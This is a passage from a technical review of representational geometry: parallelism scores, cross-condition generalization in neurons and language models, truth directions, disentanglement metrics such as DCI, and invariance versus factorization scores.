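Bernardi and colleagues applied all three measures to two monkeys that had learned a task with hidden rules. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning, and the correct action reversed for every image. Once the monkeys had tried one image under the new rules, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under those rules, so they had inferred the switch. The team calls the active set of rules the "context", but "rule set" is clearer here because it is one of the classes in this analysis.

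Rule set, reward and action combine to make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to rule set, reward and action. The team tested all 35 on 1,378 neurons, of which 629 were in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex.

Computing a parallelism score for a split requires pairing each condition on one side with a condition on the other. With four conditions on each side, there are 24 ways to do this, and each gives four difference vectors and six cosines between them. The team did not want to assume which pairing was right, so it reported the highest average cosine among the 24.

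Choosing the best of 24 pairings raises the score expected by chance. In random data, the average cosine varies around zero from one pairing to the next, so the highest of the 24 is usually positive. The team therefore shuffled the condition labels 1,000 times, separately for each neuron, and searched for the best pairing in every shuffled dataset too. They counted a score as evidence only if it stood out from the shuffled scores. Alleman and colleagues use the pairing given by the known properties of the inputs, so their baseline is close to zero, and a score of 0.3 in one paper isn't directly comparable to 0.3 in the other.

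To measure cross-condition generalization, the team trained classifiers on three conditions from each side, tested them on the remaining two, and averaged the results over every possible choice of training conditions. For the baseline, they moved the eight conditions to random positions while keeping the total variance the same. This baseline is demanding because a linear classifier can usually decode most splits from random positions.

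In the second after an image appeared, classifiers could decode nearly all 35 splits in all three areas, and the shattering dimensionality was 0.88 or 0.89. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, they decoded the rule set with an accuracy of about 0.9, but cross-condition generalization for the rule set was at chance because the direction separating the two rule sets changed from one condition to another. Just before an image appeared, decoding accuracy in the anterior cingulate cortex was also about 0.9, but cross-condition generalization reached about 0.8. Decoding accuracy alone could not have distinguished these two cases.

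Before the image appeared, the rule set and the previous reward also generalized across conditions in all three areas. The previous action did so in the two frontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although classifiers could decode it there. The team compared these results with simulated data in which the eight conditions sat at the corners of a box, so that the differences for each variable were perfectly parallel. When they adjusted the box to match the measured cross-condition generalization, its shattering dimensionality was always lower than that of the recorded data. The differences in the brain were therefore consistent enough to support generalization, but not identical.

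The evidence on behaviour is less clear. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalization for the rule set dropped significantly in all three areas, but ordinary decoding accuracy did not. In the two frontal areas, though, the drops were about the same size. Generalization fell by 0.07 and decoding by 0.06 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and by 0.07 and 0.05 in the anterior cingulate. The decoding drops there were not significant because the estimates were about three times as uncertain, so these data cannot show that errors affect generalization but not decoding.

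The team recorded most of the neurons at different times and combined them afterwards, which removes most information about how they vary together from trial to trial. This doesn't affect the parallelism score, which depends only on averages, but it can affect a classifier's accuracy, which also depends on the shape of the noise.

The same team then trained an artificial network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as above 4 or not, so they knew which concepts mattered. In the network's last hidden layer, linear classifiers could decode all 35 splits of the eight digits, and the shattering dimensionality was 0.96. Only the two splits that it was trained to classify had parallelism and cross-condition generalization above the random baselines. A split such as {1, 2, 3, 5} against {4, 6, 7, 8} was easy to decode but had no consistent direction.

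### Accuracy below chance

If cross-condition accuracy is far below 50%, the classifier has found a real difference between the classes, but its sign is reversed in the new condition. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 epilepsy patients, who used a joystick to chase prey around a screen. The team trained a classifier to tell from neural activity whether the patient's avatar was on the left or the right, then tested it on the position of the prey.

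Accuracy was 0.73 for the prey that the patient went on to catch and 0.32 for the other prey. Both values were far outside the range that shuffled labels produced. Reversing every answer of a classifier that is right 32% of the time makes it right 68% of the time, so the team concludes that the left-right axis for the other prey is flipped. The parallelism score is negative when an axis is flipped. A badly placed cutoff alone could not explain the result, because with classes of equal size it can lower accuracy only to 50%.

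Reversals also make averages hard to interpret. The average of 0.73 and 0.32 is 0.525, which looks like no generalization, although the direction carries over in both cases. Tests for cross-condition generalization therefore need to detect deviations above and below chance and include results for individual contexts as well as the mean.

### What makes differences parallel

A network trained for a concept may not give it a constant direction, because that also depends on the type of neuron, the inputs and what else the network has to learn.

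Alleman and colleagues trained small networks to sort four random clusters of points into two classes of two clusters each. Networks with tanh neurons, whose output levels off for large positive and large negative inputs, developed high parallelism and cross-condition generalization for the trained classes and became worse at separating the clusters in other ways. Networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input, kept more of the original arrangement of the clusters.

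The difference between ReLU and tanh networks comes from which inputs can change a neuron's weights. A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that already activate it, so training strengthens its initial responses, and different neurons come to respond to different clusters. A tanh neuron learns most from inputs to which it responds weakly, which evens out its response within each class. The digit network of Bernardi and colleagues used tanh neurons, which may partly explain its tidy result.

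Yang and colleagues solved a simpler case exactly. In a two-layer network without any nonlinearity, and under some assumptions about symmetry and training speed, parallelism at the end of training is

(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

where νₓ and ν_y are the interaction ratios of the inputs and of the training targets. If the targets label each concept separately, ν_y is 0 and the score reaches 1 however tangled the inputs are. Even a small interaction in the targets can matter, though. With νₓ = 1 and ν_y = 0.04, the targets themselves have a parallelism of 0.92, but the network ends at 0.67.

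Parallelism gets closer to 1 in deeper linear networks, but it often stays well below 1 in practical networks. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, it rose and fell during training before settling. Yang and colleagues also prove that, in their model, passing values through a ReLU or a smooth function similar to tanh makes the class differences less parallel. They found the same effect in DINOv3, an image model, and Gemma 4, a language model, where removing the nonlinearity made linear probes generalize better. An analyst may therefore get a more consistent direction from the values just before a nonlinear step than from those just after it.

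The training data can also tie a concept to its context. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025), del Río, Florea and colleagues trained models to name the shape of objects in computer-generated scenes, where cubes and cylinders each appeared in only some of the colours. With eight colours, the models were highly accurate on familiar combinations of shape and colour but almost always wrong on new ones, where guessing would have been right 33% of the time. They had apparently learned to use colour as a clue to shape. More training images of the same kind did not help, but increasing the number of colours to 216 raised accuracy on new combinations by up to 89 percentage points.

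The models that did better on new combinations also had more parallel shape differences, with a correlation of 0.73. Since the models had different training data, the correlation does not show that parallelism caused the better performance. Both could result from data in which colour predicts shape less well.

### Language models that infer a hidden rule

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, provide more direct evidence by turning the monkeys' task into text. A model reads a nonsense word such as "baf", answers "left" or "right", and is told whether it has won $25, $5 or nothing. Occasionally, all the correct answers reverse without warning. In some sessions, models from the Llama and Qwen families recovered after a single error and answered correctly for words they had not yet seen under the new rule set. Their embeddings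 in these sessions showed the same kind of consistent geometry for the rule set as the monkeys' neurons, mainly in the middle and higher layers.

Zeng and Wang then fine-tuned models on sequences from the task, which raised parallelism by about 33% and cross-condition generalization by about 13%. They also trained the higher layers directly towards this geometry, which made sessions with successful inference 2.7 times as common. This supports a causal role for the geometry, although such training could also have changed the models in other ways.

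### Function vectors and concept vectors

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. After "hot → cold, big → small", a model will continue "clean" with "dirty". Earlier researchers found that this ability depends largely on a few attention heads, and they called the sum of those heads' outputs a *function vector*. Adding this vector to the embeddings in a different prompt can make the model perform the task there, so many researchers assumed that the vector represented the concept itself, here "antonym".

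Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and causes. They prompted four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on each relation in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. A relation's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to its function vector from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of prompt had an average cosine of 0.90.

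These cosines compare whole vectors rather than class differences, so they are weak evidence against invariance. In the original cat and dog example, the average indoor dog (2, 0, 0) and the average outdoor dog (2, 3, 0) have a cosine of only 0.55, although dog minus cat is identical in both settings. Function vectors could likewise contain a large component for the prompt format that subtracting one relation's vector from another's would remove. The results do show that a function vector used on its own, as is common, contains a great deal besides the concept.

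Opiełka and colleagues also looked for attention heads with similar outputs whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format. The sum of these heads' outputs is a *concept vector*. The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, with no overlap among the top five in any of the models. Concept vectors clustered by relation across formats, partly because of how the team chose the heads.

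A steering test avoids this circularity. The prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". The team then added an antonym vector to push Llama 3.1 70B towards "sweet". The table shows the change in probability, in percentage points, of the word or word piece that gained most.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
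| Open-ended French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector carried over the language or layout of the prompts it came from, while the concept vector had a similar effect each time. But across all the tests, concept vectors had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and they did almost nothing unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. The heads that represent a relation most consistently therefore differ from those that do most to make the model carry it out.

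### Truth and negation

Several teams have trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones inside language models, and call the resulting weights a truth direction. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. In 2024, Bürger and others explained this with two directions. One, t_G, separates true from false in the same way for all statements. The other, t_P, reverses when the statement contains "not". The true-minus-false difference is then t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. This is the same split into shared and interaction parts as in the outdoor dogs example. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two directions.

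Bürger and others studied one layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer, mainly in the 32-layer model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false statements of the same form almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, when tested on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", it gave nearly every false statement a higher score than the true ones.

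A likely explanation is that the early layers record whether the city and the country belong together. The affirmative statement is true because "Paris" and "France" belong together, while the negated statement is true because "Paris" and "Australia" don't. A probe that detected only this match would be right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negated one.

The balance between the two directions shifts with depth. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and others had studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and the probe also worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions reflect a stage in the model's processing, not a general property of how models represent truth.

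In an earlier study, *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and worked on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they tested Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, in the middle of the transition that Poulis and colleagues describe, so a deeper layer might have done better. They also counted any result better than chance as a success, and beating chance is weak evidence that the direction is the same.

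The direction also depends on the prompt and the task. When Poulis and colleagues put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probe weights for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the weights found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar weights. A probe trained on an easier task sometimes failed on a harder one because the harder task had a different usable direction. For example, a probe trained on statements that counted two cities scored 0.57 on statements that counted five, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82.

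*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models contain truth directions ranging from ones that work across many domains to ones that work in only one. Probes trained on one domain often did poorly on another, but a single probe trained on all the domains did well. A version of the cosine that accounts for the covariance of the embeddings predicted almost perfectly how well a probe from one domain would work in another (R² = 0.98). As with function vectors, steering with the less general directions had a stronger effect on behaviour.

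## What disentanglement requires

Many researchers would call an embedding disentangled if its class differences stayed the same in every context. Most formal definitions of disentanglement require more, and common scores mainly measure the extra requirements.

### One concept per unit, or one per subspace

Much of the work on disentanglement uses variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the image from that list. Researchers call each number a unit, and they use the word "factors" for the properties that differ between images, such as an object's size or colour.

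*Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) describes three standard criteria. *Disentanglement* in the narrow sense means that each unit captures at most one factor. *Completeness* means that each factor is captured by a single unit. *Informativeness* is how much all the units together reveal about the factors.

If the first two criteria hold, an analyst can read an object's size from one unit and ignore the others. But both criteria depend on the choice of axes. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) points out that rotating an ideal set of units makes the individual units lose their meaning without making the reconstructed images worse.

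A looser definition gives each factor its own subspace, which can have several dimensions and any choice of axes. Position on a flat surface, for example, takes two numbers, but they need not be the horizontal and vertical coordinates. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) therefore accepts a rotation within the position subspace but not one that mixes position with colour.

### The symmetry-group definition

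*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement using transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest alone. In its example, a single object on a grid can move horizontally or vertically, reappearing at the opposite edge when it leaves the grid, and can change colour around a circle of hues. These changes form a *group*, a set of transformations that can be chained and undone. The group splits into three subgroups, for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

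A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets two conditions. First, each change in the world must correspond to a transformation of the embeddings, so that moving the object and then embedding it gives the same result as embedding it and then applying the transformation. Second, the embedding space must divide into independent subspaces, each of which only one subgroup can change.

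Under this definition, some factors cannot be disentangled. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. The group of 3D rotations therefore does not split into one independent part per axis, and a representation has to keep all 3D rotations in one subspace. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (Pfau, Higgins and colleagues, 2020) explains that this limits analogies made by adding difference vectors. Addition gives the same result in any order, so it cannot reproduce 3D rotations. An analogy that combines a rotation with a change of lighting is still well defined, because those two changes can happen in either order.

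The definition also depends on the chosen split. An embedding that mixes horizontal with vertical position is entangled if the analyst treats them as two subgroups, but disentangled if the analyst treats them as one. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group may even split into parts that mix position with colour. They suggest that an agent could discover the natural split by acting in the world, but leave that problem open.

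They call a disentangled representation *linear* if each subgroup acts on its subspace through a matrix. This differs from the linear representation hypothesis, as their example shows. It places the columns of the grid around a circle, so four columns would have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Moving from column 1 to column 2 adds (−1, 1) whatever the object's row or colour, but moving from column 2 to column 3 adds (−1, −1), which is perpendicular. The four steps around the circle add up to zero, so averaging the effect of "one step right" over all columns would give a zero vector, even though the representation meets the definition. The definition guarantees a constant difference only between two fixed values, such as column 1 and column 2.

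### Additivity, independence and right angles

If each concept controls its own subspace, the embedding is a sum of one vector per concept value, as in the original cat and dog example. This *additive factorization* is enough to make a class difference the same in every context. Additional properties can each make the embeddings easier to interpret in a different way.

| Property | Example: dog minus cat, outdoors minus indoors | What it adds |
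|---|---|---|
| Additivity alone | (2, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0) | The class difference is the same in every context |
| Independent directions | (2, 0, 0), (1, 3, 0) | Some linear readout for "dog" ignores the background |
| Cross-concept orthogonality | (2, 2, 0), (−3, 3, 0) | The mean difference is itself such a readout |
| Axis alignment | (2, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) | A single number is such a readout |

When only additivity holds, the parallelism score can be 1 even though no linear classifier separates the classes. In the top row, if indoor cats are at 0 on the first axis, then indoor dogs are at 2, outdoor cats at 4 and outdoor dogs at 6, so no cutoff separates cats from dogs.

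The second row is a sheared version of the original cat and dog example. Outdoor cats move from (0, 3, 0) to (1, 3, 0) and outdoor dogs from (2, 3, 0) to (3, 3, 0), while the indoor animals stay where they were. Dog minus cat is still (2, 0, 0) in both settings. But going outdoors now moves every animal 1 unit along the dog direction, so cats project to 0 and 1 and dogs to 2 and 3. A cutoff at the midpoint between the class means, 1.5, is only 0.5 units from outdoor cats and indoor dogs, whereas every group was 1 unit from the cutoff in the original example. If the embeddings in each group were normally distributed along this direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error rate for those two groups would rise from about 2% to 16%.

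The weights (3, −1, 0), which are 18 degrees from the mean difference, avoid the problem because they give both groups of cats a score of 0 and both groups of dogs a score of 6. The shear therefore does little harm if an analyst fits a classifier to all four groups, but it matters more when some combinations are missing from the training data.

### Why generalization can force both properties

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) studies what happens when training data cover only some combinations of concepts. It focuses on models such as CLIP, which places images and captions in the same space so that the embedding of "a photo of a person" can serve as a linear classifier for images. This classifier should recognize the person both in common pictures of a cat on a person and in rare pictures of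 a person on a cat.

They set three requirements for linear classifiers trained on a fixed set of embeddings.

- *Divisibility*: the classifiers' decision regions leave room for every combination of concept values.
- *Transferability*: classifiers trained on any permitted training set label every combination correctly.
- *Stability*: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

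For yes-or-no concepts and standard training, they prove that embeddings can meet these requirements only if they are additive and the difference vectors of different concepts are perpendicular. For k concepts, a permitted training set can be either one starting combination plus the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept, or any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 of the 2ᵏ combinations, which is one more than half. With two concepts, both rules mean training on three of the four groups.

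Standard training here means gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, the direction of its weights converges to that of the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points, called *support vectors*. This boundary cuts the shortest line segment between the two classes in half at a right angle, where each class includes all weighted averages of its points.

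In the original cat and dog example, any three groups give weights in the direction (1, 0, 0) and a cutoff of 1, which correctly classify the remaining group. The results are different in the sheared example.

| Group missing from training | Direction of the weights | Result for the missing group |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor cats | (3, −1, 0) | Correct |
| Outdoor cats | (1, 0, 0) | Exactly on the boundary |
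| Indoor dogs | (1, 0, 0) | Exactly on the boundary |
| Outdoor dogs | (3, −1, 0) | Correct |

The shear thus breaks both transferability and stability, although dog minus cat is the same indoors and outdoors.

The general proof begins with a training set of one starting combination and its k neighbours. Only one of these has a different value of concept i from the rest, such as "dog" when the others are "cat". As the only member of its class, it must be a support vector. If we scale the weights in the usual way, support vectors score exactly +1 or −1. Every combination is the only member of its class in some permitted training set, and stability means the classifier is the same for all of these sets. Every combination therefore scores +1 or −1, so no other concept can affect the score for concept i.

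The lone example is one end of the shortest segment, and the other end is a weighted average of the remaining points. Uselis and colleagues show that all the weight falls on the starting combination. If some weight went to a combination in which another concept, j, had changed, the score for j's original value would fall along the segment from the lone example to the average. We can build a second training set around the lone example, so that the starting combination becomes the lone one. The new segment, from its average to the starting combination, has the same length and direction as the first. Along it, the score for j's original value can only rise or stay level, because the segment ends at a point where j has that value. Equal displacements change a linear score by the same amount, so the extra weight must be zero.

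The shortest segment therefore joins two embeddings that differ only in concept i. Its length and direction depend only on the classifier's fixed weights, so changing concept i adds the same vector in every context, which makes the embeddings additive. This vector is parallel to the weights for concept i, so the encoding and readout directions coincide. Since changing concept j must not alter the score for concept i, the difference vectors for the two concepts must be perpendicular.

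The converse also holds. If the embeddings are additive and orthogonal, any line from one class to the other is the difference vector for concept i plus some combination of vectors perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the line can't be shorter than the difference vector. Two embeddings that differ only in concept i are separated by exactly the length of that vector, and every permitted training set contains such a pair. All the training sets therefore lead to the same correct classifier.

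These are right angles under the ordinary dot product. The learning rule gives a reason to prefer that product here, which answers the earlier objection that a network's output may give none. Gradient descent depends on margins measured in ordinary distance, so stretching the coordinates can change the classifier it finds.

Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear classifiers for k concepts need embeddings with at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. Two dimensions are too few for three yes-or-no concepts, for example, because the concepts have eight combinations and three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. In experiments with artificial data, cross-entropy training came close to this minimum, while training with a separate yes-or-no loss for each value usually needed about 2k dimensions. A stricter classifier, which gives one fixed score to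 every match and another to every mismatch, needs at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions for concepts with n values. For ten concepts with 100 values each, this raises the minimum from 10 to 991.

### How realistic the premises are

The necessity proof covers only yes-or-no concepts. Uselis and colleagues test real models on concepts with many values using what they call the natural extension of the result, which they have not proved to be necessary.

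The proof also assumes that the encoder (the network that produces the embeddings) is fixed and that only the classifiers are retrained on different data. Developers usually train an encoder once, on a single dataset, and the choice of dataset affects the embeddings. Uselis and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of their theory.

Exact stability is the strongest premise. Without it, linear classifiers can label every combination correctly even when the embeddings are far from additive. In one constructed case with perfect classification, sums of one vector per concept value explained only 32% of the variance. Uselis and colleagues expect stability to hold only approximately in practice, but they do not prove how close to additive the embeddings of an approximately stable model must be.

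"The same probabilities" also needs a careful definition. On perfectly separable data, gradient descent keeps increasing the size of the weights, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. Two models with the same limiting probabilities would then agree on little more than the labels. To make the condition stronger, the proof fixes the scale of the weights so that support vectors score +1 or −1.

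Finally, the theory gives each combination of concepts a single embedding, so it doesn't account for variation among real examples of the same combination. That variation can also change the direction a classifier learns.

### Evidence from CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues measured additivity in three families of image models. CLIP and SigLIP are trained on images with captions, and DINO is trained on images alone. The main tests used rendered animals, simple 2D shapes and photographs of real objects. Each dataset included every combination of its listed concepts. dSprites, the 2D shape dataset, had 180,000 combinations of colour, shape, size, orientation and position.

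The estimated vector for a value such as "red" is the average embedding of all red shapes, minus the overall mean. The predicted embedding for each shape is the sum of the vectors for that shape's values. For dSprites, this means predicting 180,000 embeddings from 49 vectors. The R² score is the share of the variance in the embeddings that the predictions account for.

R² was computed on only the part of the embeddings that linear probes for the concepts could use. This part was first whitened so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the score. In an artificial example where the embeddings had no information about one of two concepts, the raw R² was 0.99, and whitening lowered it to 0.56.

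The trained models scored 0.4–0.6 and beat the random baselines, which scored 0.12–0.42, on every dataset, but sums of concept vectors left around half of the whitened variance unexplained. The artificial example is also a reason for caution, because an embedding that represented only one of the concepts scored 0.56 there.

Difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.53–0.55, or an angle of about 57 degrees. For different concepts, the average was 0.09–0.12 in trained models and 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Training therefore seems to come much closer to making different concepts orthogonal than to giving each concept a constant direction.

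The team also trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen combinations. Models with higher R² scores were more accurate on all three datasets, and this held when the team varied the amount of training data. The result agrees with the theory, but a generally better model could have both more additive embeddings and more accurate probes without one causing the other.

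### DCI scores and harmless rotations

*DCI*, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, is a widely used set of scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The analyst trains a predictor for each concept and records how much each unit contributes to each prediction. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) sets out the calculation. If pⱼ is the share of a unit's contributions that goes to concept j, and there are K concepts, the unit's disentanglement score is

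1 + Σⱼ pⱼ log_K pⱼ.

A unit's score is 1 if it contributes to a single concept and 0 if it contributes equally to all of them. The overall disentanglement score averages the unit scores, giving more weight to units with larger contributions. Completeness applies the same kind of formula to each concept's shares across units, and informativeness depends on the predictors' errors.

In the original cat and dog example, the first number encodes the animal and the second encodes the background, so all three scores are perfect. If we rotate the two coordinates by 45 degrees, each number contributes equally to both concepts, and disentanglement and completeness fall to 0. Even a 20-degree rotation lowers both scores to about 0.16, if we measure contributions by the size of a linear predictor's weights and scale the contributions to add up to 1 for each concept. Yet dog minus cat is still the same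 indoors and outdoors, and a linear classifier works as well as before.

*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) shows the same effect by comparing scores on artificial representations. On DCI, a purely rotated representation scored 0.40 for disentanglement, 0.40 for completeness and 1.00 for informativeness. A deliberately entangled one did not score much lower, with 0.28, 0.28 and 1.00. DCI scores can also be too high. Another representation got 1.00 on all three even though it failed the paper's definition of modularity, which requires each part of the code to depend on only one factor.

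Other scores that compare single units have a similar problem. The mutual information gap compares the two units most informative about each factor. In *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, it was near zero for a well-organized but rotated representation and higher for a highly entangled one. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of these metrics, argues that a good metric should be robust to such misalignment of the axes.

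The penalty makes sense for someone who wants to read single units, but it misleads someone who wants to know whether a class difference is constant, because that doesn't depend on the axes. The two aims are easy to confuse, since recent papers often allow subspaces in their definition of disentanglement and then report DCI. For example, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks for one factor per "unit (or subspace)" but uses DCI disentanglement as one of its two main measures.

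High informativeness doesn't show that a linear classifier can extract a concept either, because a more flexible predictor can succeed where every linear classifier fails. In the example with cats at 0 and 4 and dogs at 2 and 6, a predictor with several cutoffs would be right every time. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) adds a score called explicitness, which measures how much capacity a predictor needs to use the representation.

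### Why unlabelled data are not enough

An analyst can use labels to choose which embeddings to average, but many methods try to find concepts without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible in general without assumptions about both the model and the data.

Suppose that the size and brightness of the objects in some images vary independently, each following the same bell curve. We could describe every image by its size and brightness, or by the sum and difference of the two, suitably scaled. The sum and difference are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a generator that used them could produce exactly the same collection of images. We therefore can't tell from the images alone which description is right.

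Locatello and colleagues extend this argument to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. They show that infinitely many reversible transformations of such a set mix every factor into every unit without changing the overall distribution. Some of these transformations are nonlinear, so unlike a rotation, they can also destroy additivity.

The team also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods designed to produce disentangled units. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the team found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not seem to require fewer examples for learning later tasks. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a model can sometimes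 count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

The theorem does not rule out every unsupervised method. Pfau and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can be enough for disentanglement under the symmetry-group definition if the true distances between data points are known and each factor has a suitable kind of curvature, as 3D rotations do. But they leave open how to learn those distances.

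### Learning from differences

Pairs of inputs provide some of the missing information. With an ordinary contrastive pair, the analyst knows which concept changed. In *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) ask whether pairs can still help when several unknown concepts change at once. A social media post and a reply to it might differ in tone, topic and language, and such pairs are much easier to collect than carefully matched prompts.

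The *sparse shift autoencoder* works on the differences between paired embeddings. It compresses each difference into a short list of numbers, which ideally record how much each concept changed, and reconstructs the difference from that list. Each number has its own vector in the reconstruction, and these vectors can serve as steering vectors.

A language model may represent far more concepts than its embeddings have dimensions, so an analyst can't recover all of them from an embedding. Taking the difference between paired embeddings cancels the concepts that stay the same within every pair, so the method has to recover only those that change.

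Joshi and colleagues prove in two stages that the method works. They assume that embeddings are a linear function of the concepts, that the vectors for the changing concepts are linearly independent, and that the observed changes are varied enough to span all of those concepts. Under these assumptions, accurate reconstruction recovers the concept changes up to an invertible linear transformation. The recovered numbers together contain the right information, but each one may still mix several concepts, such as tone and language.

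To separate the concepts, the method also keeps the number of nonzero entries in the lists low. If only the language changes between two texts, the correct list has one nonzero entry, while a list that mixes language with tone usually has two. Over many pairs with different sets of changes, the correct concepts give the fewest nonzero entries. Under further conditions on which concepts change together, the method recovers each concept's direction, but not the order or scale of the entries. If tone and language changed together in every pair, keeping the number of nonzero entries low would not separate them. In practice, the method limits the total size of the entries instead of the number of nonzero ones, because the number is hard to optimize. Joshi and colleagues report accurate steering of single concepts in embeddings from Llama 3.1.

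Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, use the model's behaviour in place of paired inputs. In their example, a language model guesses from a short biography whether a person earns a six-figure salary, and its answer depends on occupation and, for middle-income jobs, on gender. They group inputs by the model's answer and assume that, for each concept, changing that concept alone would move some inputs from one group to another. If this holds and the answers depend log-linearly on the concepts, their method also recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

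In a test with two artificial factors mixed linearly, an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.30 for disentanglement, 0.36 for completeness and 1.0 for informativeness. With the added constraints, all three scores were 1.0. The DCI penalty for rotation is useful here because the aim was to recover each factor as a separate unit. In their study of why real models refuse requests, where the true concepts are unknown, Goyal and colleagues note that they cannot verify the assumption.

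Sparse shift autoencoders have a similar limitation. The proof assumes that a concept's vector is the same in every context, so getting one vector per concept from the method is not evidence that the model represents concepts that way. To check this, an analyst would still have to compare each concept's difference vectors across contexts.

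## Discarding other variation or keeping it in separate dimensions

Changes in pose, background or lighting alter a photograph's embedding even when the object stays the same. If this variation lies along the class difference, it can move a cat's embedding across the boundary between cats and dogs. A network can avoid this by discarding information about the background, or by keeping it in dimensions that the class difference doesn't use, where it remains available for other tasks.

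Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, call these strategies *invariance* and *factorization* and give each a score. Invariance here means that an embedding barely moves when the background changes, whereas earlier it meant that a direction is the same in every context. Factorization here requires separate dimensions but, unlike the additive factorization discussed earlier, allows the background to affect each class differently.

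### The two scores

To score a parameter such as background, Lindsey and Issa make several versions of each scene that differ only in that parameter. They compute the variance of the embeddings across the versions, add it up over all dimensions and average it over scenes. This gives var(param). The variance across all the images together is var(all), and

invariance = 1 − var(param) / var(all).

For factorization, they average each scene's embeddings over its versions, which leaves mainly the effects of the other parameters. They then find the principal components of these averages and keep the leading ones that together hold 90% of the variance. These components span the "other-parameter subspace", and

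factorization = 1 − var(param inside the other-parameter subspace) / var(param).

In the original cat and dog example, dog minus cat is (2, 0, 0) and going outdoors adds (0, 3, 0). If going outdoors adds (1, 3, 0) instead, the squared length of this step is 10, so the background variance is 10/4 = 2.5. The animal adds a variance of 1, so invariance to background is 1 − 2.5/3.5 = 0.29. Averaging over backgrounds leaves only the difference between cats and dogs, so the other-parameter subspace is the first axis. The background variance along that axis is 0.25, so factorization is 1 − 0.25/2.5 = 0.9. The table compares this case with other possible effects of the background.

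| Going outdoors adds | Invariance to background | Factorization of background | Cats on the first axis | Dogs on the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 0) | 0.31 | 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| (1, 3, 0) | 0.29 | 0.9 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.31 | 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 5 |
| (0.3, 0, 0) | 0.98 | 0 | 0, 0.3 | 2, 2.3 |

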